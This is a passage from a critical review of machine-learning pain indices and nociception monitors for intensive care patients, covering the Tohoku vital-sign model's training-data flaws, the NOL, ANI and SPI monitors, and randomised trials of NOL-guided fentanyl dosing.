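Another patient had a CPOT score of 0 while the model's estimate was high. Notes from the same hour record that the patient complained of shortness of breath and that CPOT was rising, so the 0 was probably a recording error. Watanabe and colleagues count this as a success for the model and suggest that the high estimates over the rest of the day reflected continuing breathlessness. Opioids also relieve breathlessness, so an alarm could have helped this patient. But if breathlessness raises the index, a nurse cannot use the index to distinguish breathlessness from pain, and a breathless patient may need a change to the ventilator settings first.

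### Which patients the model was trained on

The index is intended for patients who cannot report their own pain, and most of Tohoku's patients were not in that group. Only 24% were on a ventilator, and half left intensive care within 22 hours. Of the RASS scores nurses recorded, 43% were for alert and calm patients, and about an eighth were −4 or −5, meaning deeply sedated or unarousable. Kobayashi and colleagues list including patients who could communicate as a limitation. They scored these patients with CPOT too, so that the index could cover the whole stay in intensive care, and trained the model on those scores rather than on the patients' own reports.

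If the team had also recorded what the alert patients in its dataset said about their pain, it could have checked the index against self-report. The 2023 paper also does not report the AUROC separately for each level of sedation. Performance in deeply sedated patients could be much poorer than the overall figure of 0.90, since most of the comparisons behind that figure involve patients who were more awake.

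Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the index may work in patients who cannot show behaviour, such as those on neuromuscular blocking drugs. The training data do not support this, because CPOT is invalid in paralysed patients and any scores from them would have been wrong labels. The team also excluded patients who had been on a heart-lung bypass machine, transplant recipients and people on mechanical circulatory support because their vital signs differ from those of other adults.

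### The same patients in training and testing

For the 2021 model, the team randomly assigned 90% of the assessments to training and 10% to testing. None of the three Tohoku papers mentions keeping each patient's assessments in the same set. Without that step, nearly every patient in the test data would also have been in the training data, because the first model's data averaged 7.5 usable assessments per patient.

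This could raise the score in two ways. Some patients are in pain much more often than others, so if age, sex, RASS and typical blood pressure together identify a patient, the forest can predict the label partly from the patient's identity. The recordings may also overlap. When a nurse scores a patient at 2:00 and again at 2:30 because the pain is obvious, the two examples share half an hour of readings and probably have the same label. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the forest is tested partly on readings it was trained on.

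The size of the effect is unknown, but it is probably smaller than in the Parkinson's voice recordings because a patient's pain changes during the day. The team could have answered the question with data it already had. To study fentanyl, it collected records from 326 later patients whose data had not been used to build the model. These records included 22,017 CPOT assessments, 580 of them with a score of 3 or more, which is enough for a good estimate of the AUROC. The 2023 paper reports only these patients' average index before and after the drug.

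A model is more likely to learn to recognise individual patients when its training data come from fewer people. *Prediction of pain intensity in the intensive care unit* describes a model from the Main Military Hospital of Tunis, trained on 1,012 samples from 37 patients, about 27 per patient. Its AUROC was 0.87, and its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over different thresholds, was 0.63. RASS was again the most important input, followed by blood pressure and age. Weight and tobacco use also contributed.

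Age, weight and smoking do not change from hour to hour, so they cannot show when a patient's pain gets worse. They could easily identify individuals in a group of 37, so unless the researchers kept each patient's samples together, the model may partly have learned who tended to be in pain. The researchers conclude in the abstract that vital signs are objective in pain monitoring, but 37 patients and a nurse's sedation score are not enough evidence for that. The Tunis team did collect its data prospectively, which gives better control over timing than using old records.

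### Whether the index is a probability

An index of 45 is supposed to mean a 45% chance that a nurse would score the patient's pain at 3 or more. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs. Oversampling normally makes a model poorly calibrated because pain is far more common in the training data than in the hospital.

The approximate correction uses odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

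real odds of pain = odds given by the index × (painful ÷ painless cases in the hospital) ÷ (painful ÷ painless cases in training)

If ADASYN was used at its usual setting, which makes painful and painless cases equally common in training, the last ratio is 1. The hospital's ratio is 33 ÷ 967, or 0.034. An index of 50 means odds of 1, so the real odds would be 0.034 and the real probability about 3%. An index of 80 would mean a real probability of about 12%, and an index of 90 about 23%. These figures are rough because ADASYN places its artificial cases unevenly.

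The fentanyl data suggest that the index does run far too high. The 326 patients had an average index of 32.3 just before the dose and 31.2 an hour later. If the index were accurate, nearly a third of them would have scored 3 or more an hour after receiving a strong painkiller, about twelve times the 2.6% of assessments that reached that score over their whole stay. They were probably in pain more often than usual around the time of the dose, but a twelvefold increase is unlikely.

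Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Developers can measure how often nurses score 3 or more at each level of the index, then convert the index to that frequency. This doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUROC. Neither Kobayashi paper describes such a conversion, and until developers make one, staff should not treat the number on the screen as a percentage.

The index does not measure pain intensity either, although the press release suggests that it can, because its average rises with the CPOT score. A patient with typical signs of moderate pain could have a higher index than one in severe pain whose vital signs barely change. Such errors would matter a great deal if the index were used to adjust painkiller doses, as Tohoku University proposes.

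### A small fall after fentanyl

A useful index should fall when treatment works. The 326 patients each received 25 to 100 micrograms of fentanyl. The team divided them by whether their CPOT score then dropped by at least 1 point, and compared the two groups.

| | Patients | Index before fentanyl | Index an hour later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPOT improved | 58 | 44.7 | 41.5 |
| CPOT did not improve | 268 | 29.6 | 28.9 |

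The fall of 3.2 points was statistically significant (P = 0.020), but the fall of 0.7 was not. Everyone received fentanyl, so the drug's effect on pulse and breathing does not by itself explain the difference. However, the dose per kilogram varied, and patients who received more may have become sleepier. Sleepiness would lower their CPOT and RASS scores, and therefore the index, even if they were still in pain.

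A fall of 3.2 points is too small for a nurse to use, because individual values in this group had a standard deviation of about 27. Even after treatment, the patients who had improved had a much higher average index than the other patients had before treatment. The comparison may somewhat understate the model's performance, because a single dose of fentanyl has largely worn off after an hour, and an index that summarises a whole hour responds slowly. Many of the 268 may also have started with a CPOT score of 0, which cannot improve. But a nurse could not judge whether the last dose was enough from a display that takes an hour to move by 3 points.

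### Models trained on patients' own reports

Using patients' own pain ratings as labels keeps the nurse's judgement out of the labels, though it can still affect the inputs. In *Improving Pain Assessment Using Vital Signs and Pain Medication*, Padhee, Nave and colleagues (2022) used five years of records from 496 patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The patients had sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain that can last for weeks. They rated their pain from 0 to 10, and the model predicted whether each score was 0 to 5 or 6 to 10.

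The model was right 60.3% of the time using six vital signs. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when the researchers added the type and dose of painkillers and whether staff had given them. Staff give hydromorphone largely because a patient has reported severe pain, so the drug record indirectly reflects the self-report. The model could also have used the absence of painkillers to predict a score of 0, since many of those scores came from outpatient visits, when patients were presumably less likely to be receiving hospital painkillers.

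For a patient who cannot speak, the drug record would reflect only the staff's guesses about pain. If nurses missed the pain and gave nothing, a model using that record would tend to miss it too. The 60.3% from vital signs is therefore the more relevant result, and it is consistent with the weak associations in the Quebec emergency records. Padhee and colleagues acknowledge that opioids alter vital signs and that prescribing differs between hospitals. They intend the model to supplement self-report, and had not tested it elsewhere.

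The iHurt study in California used sensors instead of hospital records and was much more accurate. Subramanian, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Pain Recognition in Postoperative Patients*, analysed 20 patients who rated their pain while doing light physical activities after surgery. The researchers tested on each patient in turn after training on the others. Using all the signals combined, they distinguished baseline from three levels of pain with an average balanced accuracy of 81%. Breathing alone, estimated from a wristband's pulse signal, reached 83%.

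These results may reflect activity as much as pain. Patients gave ratings only while they were active, and the lowest pain level included ratings of 0. If the baseline recordings came from rest, a model could succeed by detecting exertion, which makes people breathe faster. Breathing distinguished baseline from the lowest pain level (85%) better than from the highest (76%), the reverse of what one would expect from a pain detector. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the small number of severe ratings, and they could well be right. They tried many combinations of features, window lengths and algorithms on only 20 patients and reported the best, which inflates accuracy.

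### Testing at other hospitals

A model can depend on practices at the hospital whose records it was trained on, such as how often nurses score pain or which sedative they prefer. The usual check is external validation, testing the model on patients from another hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care, such as death or sepsis. Researchers had externally validated 84 of them (14.7%). The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases.

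An average fall would lower the 2023 Tohoku model's mean from 0.873 to about 0.84, which would still be respectable. Pain models might lose more, because nurses' scoring habits vary more than the definition of death does. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no clear difference between models that predicted death and those that predicted other outcomes, but their review did not cover pain scores.

Liao and colleagues externally validated their model, which predicts pain in the two hours after removal of the breathing tube. Its AUROC was 0.785 on held-out patients in Chengdu and 0.772 on 124 patients at a hospital in Rugao. The researchers recorded blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation when the tube came out, but they report none of these as independent predictors. The model uses the CPOT score at that moment, age, body-mass index, smoking, severity of illness, sedatives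 during surgery, use of a painkiller pump and the time since the tube came out.

The study excluded patients whose communication problems or reduced consciousness prevented an accurate pain assessment. A pain model has therefore worked at a second hospital, but mostly in patients who could report their pain, and vital signs seemed to contribute little to it. One set of readings at the end of ventilation reveals little about what continuous recordings could add, so this result is only weak evidence against the Tohoku approach.

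The Tohoku papers come from a single unit. In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues named an open-label randomised trial at several hospitals as the next step towards practical use. A trial could avoid part of the labelling problem, because researchers would not need to know how much pain each patient felt. They could compare how much opioid patients receive, how long they spend on the ventilator, and what survivors later remember, with and without the index.

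Two years later, the project was still developing its algorithm. Tohoku University's ethics notice *集中治療におけるバイタルサインデータを用いた患者の感情可視化に関する研究* (2025) describes work with a new company, planned until April 2029, using recordings from patients admitted between 2011 and 2025. The team will examine whether vital signs alone can match nurses' scores for pain, sedation and delirium. It will also display the results in real time and ask staff what they think of the system, while staff continue to assess and treat pain as usual.

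## Nociception monitors observed in intensive care

Unlike the Tohoku index, nociception monitors need their own sensors. Companies developed most of them for surgery, when the patient is unconscious and the anaesthetist has to judge how much opioid to give. Researchers have since attached them to intensive care patients, usually without acting on the readings, to see how they change when a nurse suctions an airway or turns someone in bed.

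### What NOL estimates

The NOL finger probe holds a light sensor for the pulse, electrodes for skin conductance, a thermometer and a motion detector. The software extracts heart rate, heart rate variability, pulse-wave amplitude, skin conductance level, the number of skin conductance fluctuations, and how fast these measures are changing. A random forest converts them into a number from 0 to 100 every five seconds.

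Published descriptions disagree about whether the nociception level monitor uses temperature in its calculation. ASRA Pain Medicine (2024), a professional society, lists temperature as an input, but *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* describes temperature and movement as safeguards that do not enter the calculation. Outsiders cannot easily check because the trained random forest model is proprietary to the manufacturer, Medasense.

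The developers could not train the random forest on self-report, since all 25 of their patients were under general anaesthesia. They trained it instead to predict the combined index of stimulus and analgesia, which rises with the strength of the surgical stimulus and falls with the estimated concentration of opioid at its site of action. The same incision therefore has a lower target value when the patient has been given more opioid.

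NOL estimates how strong a stimulus is in relation to the opioid the patient has received. It distinguished harmful from harmless surgical events with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for single signals. Medasense funded the study and employed three of its authors. A low reading can result from a weak stimulus, a lot of opioid or both, so it is hard to interpret in a patient who is lying still.

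The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*, the US regulator's summary of the monitor it authorised for use during general anaesthesia, treats values from 0 to 25 as indicating adequate pain relief. A value above 25 for more than a minute may mean the patient needs more pain relief, but how far it exceeds 25 does not indicate how large the dose should be.

### The formulas for ANI and SPI

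The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) ranges from 0 for maximum nociception to 100 for complete pain relief. According to *Comparison between Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and self-reported measures for diagnosing pain*, the index uses the fluctuations in heart rate that accompany breathing. The heart speeds up slightly during each breath in and slows during each breath out, mainly because of changes in vagus nerve activity. Nociception reduces vagal activity, which makes these fluctuations smaller.

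The software takes the intervals between heartbeats over 64 seconds, rescales them so that patients are comparable, and keeps only fluctuations between 0.15 and 0.5 cycles a second. It splits the recording into four parts and measures the area the fluctuations cover in each. The smallest area, A, goes into the published formula:

ANI = 100 × (5.1 × A + 1.2) ÷ 12.8

An area of 1.2 gives an ANI of 57, and an area of 0.7 gives 37. If the heart beats with perfect regularity, as it may with a pacemaker, the area is 0 and ANI is 9, which looks like extreme nociception. Slow breathing causes a similar error. The lower limit of 0.15 cycles a second equals nine breaths a minute, so if an opioid slows a patient's breathing to eight, the heart-rate fluctuations from breathing largely drop out of the calculation and ANI can fall as if the patient were in pain.

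The Surgical Pleth Index (SPI), from GE Healthcare, needs only the light sensor on the finger:

SPI = 100 − (0.7 × pulse amplitude + 0.3 × beat interval)

The software first rescales both inputs to run from 0 to 100, partly according to the patient's own earlier readings. The weights are public, but the rescaling software is proprietary. Suppose the man in intensive care has a rescaled amplitude of 60 and a rescaled interval of 50 before nurses turn him, which gives an SPI of 43. If turning narrows his vessels and speeds his heart, so that the inputs fall to 30 and 35, his SPI rises to about 69. A vasopressor that reduced the amplitude to 30 without changing his heart rate would raise his SPI from 43 to 64 without any harmful stimulus, at least until the rescaling adapted.

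The table also includes two devices from the intensive care studies. The pupillary pain index comes from a camera that films the pupil during small electric shocks, and the skin conductance algesimeter counts fluctuations in sweating at the palm.

| Monitor | Adequate pain relief | Suggests nociception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOL (0 to 100) | 0 to 25 | Above 25 for more than a minute |
| ANI (0 to 100, reversed) | 50 to 70 | Below 50 |
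| SPI (0 to 100) | 20 to 50 | Above 50 |
| Pupillary pain index (1 to 10) | 4 or less | Above 4 |
| Skin conductance algesimeter (fluctuations a second) | 0.07 or less | Above 0.07 |

*Performance of the Surgical Pleth Index and Analgesia Nociception Index* compared SPI and ANI with self-report in volunteers and in women in labour. Both indices differed between people with and without pain, but during labour neither distinguished a pain rating of 5 from one of 7. When volunteers received the opioid remifentanil, their ANI at a rating of 5 was lower than it was without the drug. They presumably needed a stronger stimulus to reach the same rating, so ANI may have followed the stimulus more closely than the pain.

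### NOL in patients who can answer

Céline Gélinas's group in Montreal tested NOL in two pilot studies of intensive care patients who could report their pain. *Exploration of the Nociception Level (NOL) Index for Pain Assessment* (Shahiri, Richard-Lalonde and colleagues, 2019) presented the first, which observed patients during airway suctioning. The full report, published in 2020, covered 15 ventilated patients. The second study, published in 2021, observed 54 patients during chest tube removal after heart surgery. As Gélinas summarises them, NOL was higher during the painful procedures than at rest or during cuff inflation, and it rose with reported pain. In the second pilot, a cutoff of 25 adequately identified patients who rated their pain above 4 out of 10.

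The group's 2026 study, by Shahiri and colleagues, added patients who could not report their pain. Among the 18 conscious patients, NOL had a correlation of 0.65 with pain intensity, while heart rate was unrelated to reported pain during suctioning. Median NOL was 42 in the nine who rated their pain at 4 or more and 23 in the other nine. Although most of the second group denied any pain, at least a quarter of the group had values of about 29 or higher, which is above the cutoff.

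The other 21 patients had reduced consciousness. Their median NOL rose from 5.5 before suctioning to 22 during it, so at least half stayed under the surgical threshold of 25 throughout. Twelve of them had CPOT scores of 3 or more, but their median NOL was still only 23.5. A nurse who followed the surgical threshold would have left more than half of the patients showing signs of pain without extra pain relief.

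In the sedated patients, NOL did not differ significantly between those with and without signs of pain on CPOT, and the two measures correlated weakly (0.31). This does not show that NOL works worse in sedated patients. The correlation was also only 0.40 in the conscious patients, in whom NOL followed self-report fairly well, so the weak correlations may be due to CPOT. Twenty-one patients are also too few to detect a modest relationship.

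The monitor failed to produce a signal in nine of the 53 people enrolled. Swelling, cold fingers and dry skin interfered with the signal, and researchers warmed some patients' hands or moistened the skin before attaching the probe. They had already excluded the patients most likely to have signal problems, so failures would probably be more common among unselected patients.

### Deeply sedated and paralysed patients

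Bonvecchio, Vailati and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, argue against testing awake patients because fear and agitation change their signals, whereas deeply sedated patients show a purely bodily response. In Shahiri's conscious patients, NOL was unrelated to how distressing they found suctioning, which is slight evidence against this concern, though some may have misunderstood the question. Even if Bonvecchio and colleagues are right, excluding awake patients also excludes self-report, so a study can then validate NOL only as a measure of nociception.

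A retrospective study included 18 patients in a general intensive care unit near Milan, each observed for up to 72 hours. Six were on continuous neuromuscular blockade. Staff recorded 64 measurements at rest and 97 during suctioning, turning or nursing care.

| | At rest | During procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOL | 10.9 | 32.4 |
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | 123.5 | 133.1 |
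| Behavioral Pain Scale (3 to 12) | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Bispectral index (0 to 100) | 50.0 | 60.1 |

NOL rose by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of its resting values, while heart rate rose by only about a quarter of its resting standard deviation. A raised NOL is therefore much easier to recognise from a single reading than a raised heart rate, which is the main advantage of combining several signals, as NOL does.

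The bispectral index is computed from brain waves, where 100 means fully awake and 40 to 60 is the usual range for general anaesthesia. It rose by 10 points during the procedures, so some patients may have been waking up, although facial muscle activity can also raise the index in patients who are not paralysed. Bonvecchio and colleagues found no correlation between NOL and the bispectral index after allowing for stimulation, which suggests that NOL was not simply detecting arousal.

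All the measures detected the procedures in the twelve patients without neuromuscular blockade, but only NOL did in the six paralysed patients. This shows that NOL can rise in paralysed patients, but it is weak evidence that the ordinary vital signs do not. In a group of six, a heart rate increase of four or five beats a minute could easily fail to reach statistical significance, even if it matched the increase in the other twelve.

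NOL hardly correlated with the Behavioral Pain Scale during suctioning (r = 0.12). This may be partly because staff gave the minimum score of 3 to any patient too sedated or paralysed to assess. A patient with a NOL of 50 who could not grimace would then count as a disagreement between the two measures, although nobody had really applied the scale.

### ANI and behavioural scales

ANI results follow the same pattern. The index changes clearly during procedures, but its agreement with other measures is uncertain. *The validity and applications of the analgesia nociception index* lists five studies in adult intensive care, all of which found that ANI reflected nociception. In the largest, Chanques and colleagues (2017) made 969 assessments of 110 non-comatose patients. ANI correlated with the Behavioral Pain Scale at −0.30, so the two shared about 9% of their variation.

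According to Cascella, a high ANI had a high negative predictive value for moderate to severe pain, but sensitivity and specificity were limited. Negative predictive value is the share of reassuring readings that are correct. It is usually high when few patients are in pain, so a high value is weaker evidence for the monitor than it seems.

Results in deeply sedated patients conflict. ANI had a correlation of −0.47 with the behavioural scale in 21 people with traumatic brain injury, but *Measurement of Heart Rate Variability to Assess Pain*, which followed 41 patients from two medical units, found no significant correlation. That paper offers three plausible explanations: ANI may detect milder pain than the scale does, heavy sedation may suppress behaviour, or ANI may respond to stress and discomfort as well as pain. Consistent with the third, a violent film scene lowered ANI in healthy volunteers.

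*Pain prediction capacity of ANI (analgesia nociception index) in ICU patients*, a French medical thesis, tested whether ANI before a painful procedure could predict the behavioural pain score during it. The correlation was almost zero, and there was no useful threshold. Some patients had brain injuries, which may disturb the autonomic nervous system. Better evidence comes from 20 conscious burns patients, in whom ANI detected self-reported pain during dressing changes with an AUROC of 0.75.

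### When two monitors disagree

Unlike NOL and ANI monitors, the pupil-measuring device applies its own stimulus. Electrodes on the forearm, linked to the camera, deliver one-second shocks that increase from 10 to 60 milliamps in steps of 10. The device stops as soon as the pupil widens by 13%. A patient who reacts to the first shock scores 10, and one whose pupil hardly moves at 60 milliamps scores 1.

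Fratino, Peluso and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Nociception Using Quantitative Pupillometry and Skin Conductance*, used this device and a skin conductance algesimeter simultaneously on 51 unconscious patients in Brussels. Thirty-two had brain injuries and 19 were under deep sedation. The pupils suggested insufficient pain relief in 28 patients (55%), but skin conductance responded in only 15 (29%). The published counts give this breakdown:

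| | Skin conductance responded | No skin response | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil score above 4 | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Pupil score 4 or less | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 15 | 36 | 51 |

The monitors agreed in 26 patients, or 51%. Random results with the same totals would agree in about 48%. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on which monitor a doctor used, about a quarter or more than half of the patients would appear to need more pain relief.

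The experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement. Because the shocks stop when the pupil widens, patients with reactive pupils received less current than the others, which gave their sweat glands a weaker stimulus. Fratino and colleagues suggest other reasons for the disagreement, including poor skin circulation during critical illness. The patients could not say which monitor was right, and the Behavioral Pain Scale rose in only 7 of the 36 who were not on neuromuscular blocking drugs.

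In a 2024 study by Favre and colleagues that Cascella reviews, the pupils of deeply sedated patients without neurological disease responded much more to suctioning and repositioning than to a touch on the shoulder. Pupil widening of at least 12% identified the painful procedures with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 94%. These figures measure how well pupil widening can be used to distinguish the two kinds of procedure, so a patient who felt nothing during suctioning would still count as a miss if the pupil did not widen.

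### Eight hours of readings in Leiden

The most informative study of NOL in unselected patients is a chapter of a thesis by van der Wal (2025), *Targeted interventions in mechanically ventilated patients*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some patients received three times as much opioid as earlier intensive care patients had, and doctors wondered whether they needed it. A team at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands monitored 40 ventilated adults, 20 with COVID-19 and 20 without, for eight hours each.

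Most of these patients would have been poor candidates for the Montreal studies. Twenty-nine were on vasopressors or drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, 12 had an arrhythmia and 12 had swollen limbs. All but two had at least one condition that the researchers thought could affect NOL. Thirty-five had RASS scores of −4 or −5, and the other five scored −3.

Signal quality was nevertheless fairly good. The team excluded two patients whose recordings were unusable, with 98% and 100% of the values missing. Quality was good or very good in 30 of the 40 patients, meaning that less than 30% of the values were missing. In seven others, between 30% and 50% were missing, which is a lot for a monitor meant to run continuously.

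| | COVID-19 | Other patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufentanil, an opioid (micrograms/hour) | 18 | 9 |
| Propofol, a sedative (mg/hour) | 307 | 178 |
| Bispectral index | 34 | 47 |
| Time with NOL below 10 | 63% | 57% |
| Time with NOL from 10 to 25 | 22% | 33% |

NOL was below 10 about 60% of the time. Nurses noted 78 interventions, and median NOL rose from 4 before them to 25 afterwards. It rose from 4 to 32 for airway care and from 7 to 22 for position changes. Behavioral Pain Scale scores were at the minimum of 3 in 31 of the 40 patients.

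The team's method of extracting these values inflates the rise somewhat. The "before" figure is the average over a fixed 20 seconds, while the "after" figure is the average around the highest point in the next 90 seconds, so any fluctuating signal would appear to rise. Shahiri and colleagues also used values around the peak, and their patients' median NOL rose by about 4 to 6 points even during painless cuff inflation. A similar error in the Leiden data would account for only a small part of the 21-point rise.

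The 20-second average is also too short to show whether patients met the monitor's criterion for pain, which requires more than a minute above 25. Many of the responses may have been too brief to meet it.

The team also asked the nurses of half the patients for their impressions. Eighteen of 20 nurses called the day's pain relief sufficient, and none thought it excessive. Ten believed their patient had been comfortable all day. In those patients, NOL rose to a median of 19 during interventions, compared with 30 in the patients whose nurses suspected pain. Van der Wal interprets this as reasonable agreement between the monitor and the nurses. But six of the ten nurses who described signs of pain cited a higher heart rate or blood pressure, and only one cited grimacing. NOL also uses heart rate, so the nurses' impressions and the NOL values are partly based on the same signal.

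### Too much opioid, or nothing to respond to

The Leiden team labelled NOL values below 10 as possible excessive pain relief. If that label is right, most of the patients were overdosed for most of the day. The thesis discusses this conclusion but does not adopt it, because the thresholds come from surgery, long sedation may affect NOL in unknown ways, and doctors also give opioids to help patients tolerate the ventilator.

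A simpler objection is that the label of excess applies only to readings taken during a harmful stimulus, as both the thesis and Bonvecchio and colleagues state. During surgery there is nearly always a stimulus, so a NOL of 5 while the surgeon is cutting suggests that the opioid is strongly suppressing the response. An intensive care patient may lie undisturbed for hours, so the same reading may only reflect the lack of a stimulus. *The role of surgical tissue injury and intraoperative sympathetic activation* treats values below 10 as an absence of nociception. The FDA lists no range for excess, and one of its performance tests required 97.7% of readings to fall below 25 when there was no harmful stimulus.

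Little can be inferred from a low NOL value at rest. Among the conscious patients in Montreal, the median NOL before any procedure was about 6 to 8, and the median pain rating was 0. Seven of the 18 had received no painkillers in the four hours before suctioning. These patients were alert and answering questions, so excess opioid is a poor explanation for their low readings.

The Leiden data also suggest that opioids were not the main cause of low readings. The patients with COVID-19 received twice as much sufentanil as the other group, but spent only slightly more time with a NOL below 10. Among the patients with COVID-19, those whose average NOL was below 10 received less sufentanil than those who averaged 10 to 25 (16 against 20 micrograms an hour). In the other group the order was reversed, but the difference was small. However, doctors may have given more to the patients who needed more,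 which could have hidden a clearer relationship between dose and NOL.

Readings during interventions are a fairer test than resting values, and their median of 25 was at the top of the adequate range. NOL reached about 13 or more in at least three-quarters of the interventions. Most patients were therefore still responding to the procedures, which does not fit the surgical definition of excess. Some may still have received too much opioid, but the resting values cannot identify them. The evidence of deep sedation is better in the COVID-19 group, whose average bispectral index of 34 was below the usual range for general anaesthesia.

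*Description of pharmacologic pain control using the analgesia nociception index monitor* (Catalán, Cañas and colleagues, 2024) compared ANI with CPOT in ventilated patients at a clinic in Santiago, Chile. Of 85 measurements at rest, ANI put 16 in the pain range, 25 in the adequate range and 44 in the overdose range. CPOT indicated moderate pain in one. A high ANI may not mean that a patient has had too much opioid, because it mainly reflects strong vagal activity, which resting people can have without any opioid.

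*Evaluation of the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) as an indicator of discomfort* tested how well ANI detected excessive pain relief and sedation in deeply sedated children. Sensitivity was 42%, specificity 87% and AUROC 0.69. A unit that reduced drugs only when ANI was high would have missed more than half of the children the researchers judged overtreated.

If a nurse lowers a patient's fentanyl because of a low NOL reading, such as 4, the patient may be no worse off while lying still but will have less pain relief when someone later suctions his airway. The FDA warns that NOL cannot anticipate a stimulus during surgery and that staff should therefore always maintain a minimum of pain relief. The pupil test partly avoids this problem by applying a stimulus of known strength, but staff would have to give electric shocks to a patient who cannot consent to them.

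### Pain at rest and the study still under way

A rise in the Nociception Level (NOL) index during suctioning shows that a harmful or disturbing stimulus reached the brainstem and that the patient's heart, vessels and sweat glands could respond. This is useful to know when the patient is on a neuromuscular blocking drug. The rise does not show that the patient felt pain, because NOL also rises during surgery in fully anaesthetised patients. Coughing may also cause some of the rise.

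Steady pain at rest, such as a wound that aches all night, provides no clear "before" and "during" to compare. Two of NOL's main inputs, the rates of change and the number of skin conductance fluctuations, seem better suited to sudden events. In the salt infusion experiment, activity in the nerves to the skin soon fell, so a patient with constant pain might well have a low NOL. Staff could mistake this for comfort or even for excess opioid.

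Few studies have directly tested whether NOL detects pain at rest. The conscious patients in Montreal had hardly any pain between procedures, so their low resting values show that NOL is stable but not that it would detect resting pain. Shahiri and colleagues cite a pilot trial of 30 conscious surgical patients in which NOL at rest had mild to strong correlations with self-reported pain. This is encouraging, but these patients could also report their own pain.

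A larger validation study should add to this. Gélinas published the protocol in 2025, with a target of 146 patients at three hospitals in Montreal and no involvement by Medasense. It divides them into three groups:

| Group | Planned number | Standard for judging NOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can report pain | 68 | Self-report above 4 out of 10 |
| Cannot report, but can show behaviour | 62 | CPOT above 2 |
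| Can do neither (RASS −4 or −5, or paralysed) | 16 | None |

The team will observe up to two painful procedures per patient, from a wider list that includes wound care, turning and line insertion. If a patient needs an extra dose of opioid, the team will compare NOL before the dose and 15 minutes after it. Recruitment began in July 2022 and was to continue into 2026. Shahiri and colleagues published results from 39 patients in April 2026 under the same ethics project number, so these appear to be the first part of this study. Results for the full group do not seem to have been published yet.

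The third group needs a monitor most, but NOL is hardest to test in these patients. They provide no self-report or behaviour to compare it with, so the researchers can test only whether NOL rises more during a painful procedure than during a harmless one. They calculated that 13 patients would be enough to detect an average rise of 10 points. Such a rise would not establish that a patient feels pain, because it could occur in a paralysed patient who is awake and in pain or in one too deeply sedated to feel anything.

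## Randomised trials of monitor-guided pain relief

A randomised trial can test whether a monitor helps patients without establishing what its index measures. Researchers randomly assign patients to two groups, have staff use the index to guide opioid doses in one, and compare the groups' outcomes. The monitor is useful if the guided patients end up in less pain, even if it detects only nociception. Without that benefit, it matters little how well the index distinguishes an incision from a harmless touch.

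Most of these trials took place during surgery, when patients cannot report pain. These patients usually wake within hours and can then rate their pain from 0 to 10, a check that studies of deeply sedated patients lack. The ratings are only an indirect check on the monitor, because pain after waking depends on the operation and on every drug the patient received. A low rating therefore does not prove that any particular monitor reading was right.

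A trial tests a dosing rule along with the index. An index could fail because the researchers set its threshold too high, or succeed because the control group received poor treatment.

### Fentanyl dosed by NOL

The two trials most often cited in favour of NOL had nearly the same design. *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia* (Meijer, Honing and colleagues, 2020) reports the first, SOLAR, in patients having laparoscopic or robot-assisted abdominal surgery at two Dutch hospitals. In the guided group, the anaesthetist gave fentanyl when NOL stayed above 25 for a minute. In the control group, the monitor's screen was hidden, and the anaesthetist gave fentanyl when systolic pressure was above 140 mm Hg or heart rate was above 90. Both groups used the same doses, 50 to 100 micrograms for a patient over 70 kg, and anaesthetists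 could depart from the rules.

*Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia* (Fuica, Krochek and colleagues, 2022) reports the second trial, Abdomi-NOL, from a hospital in Jerusalem. It used the same NOL threshold as the first, but anaesthetists used their own judgement to give fentanyl in the control group. In both trials, the anaesthetists knew which group a patient was in, but the patients, surgeons and recovery-room nurses did not.

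The results of a third trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as double-blind, appeared in 2023. Clinicians dosed fentanyl to keep NOL under 25 in one group and by their usual practice in the control group. The table gives the NOL group's figure first in each pair.

| | SOLAR | Abdomi-NOL | Third trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 25 and 25 | 36 and 39 | 35 and 37 |
| Fentanyl during surgery | 6.4 and 6.0 micrograms/kg | 291 and 273 micrograms | 500 and 300 micrograms |
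| Morphine in the recovery room | 0.06 and 0.09 mg/kg | 0.12 and 0.11 mg/kg | 3.3 and 7.7 mg |
| Pain after waking (0 to 10) | 3.2 and 4.8 | 3.0 and 5.0 | 4.1 and 4.0 |
| Difference with NOL (95% confidence interval) | 1.6 lower (0.5 to 2.7 lower) | 1.3 lower (0.3 to 2.3 lower) | 0.1 higher (1.4 lower to 1.6 higher) |

A fall of 1.3 to 1.6 points is large enough for patients to notice. In SOLAR, 8 of the 25 guided patients had severe pain, defined by the researchers as a score of 6 or more, compared with 15 of the 25 control patients. The FDA considered both trials when it authorised the monitor. It gives the reduction in Abdomi-NOL as 1.5 points, which is adjusted for sex because women made up 67% of the guided group and 46% of the control group.

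*Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* pools the two trials. Of the 61 guided patients, 3 had pain of 7 or more, compared with 11 of the 64 others. The pooled estimate is more precise, but it comes from the same 125 patients, so it does not count as a third positive result.

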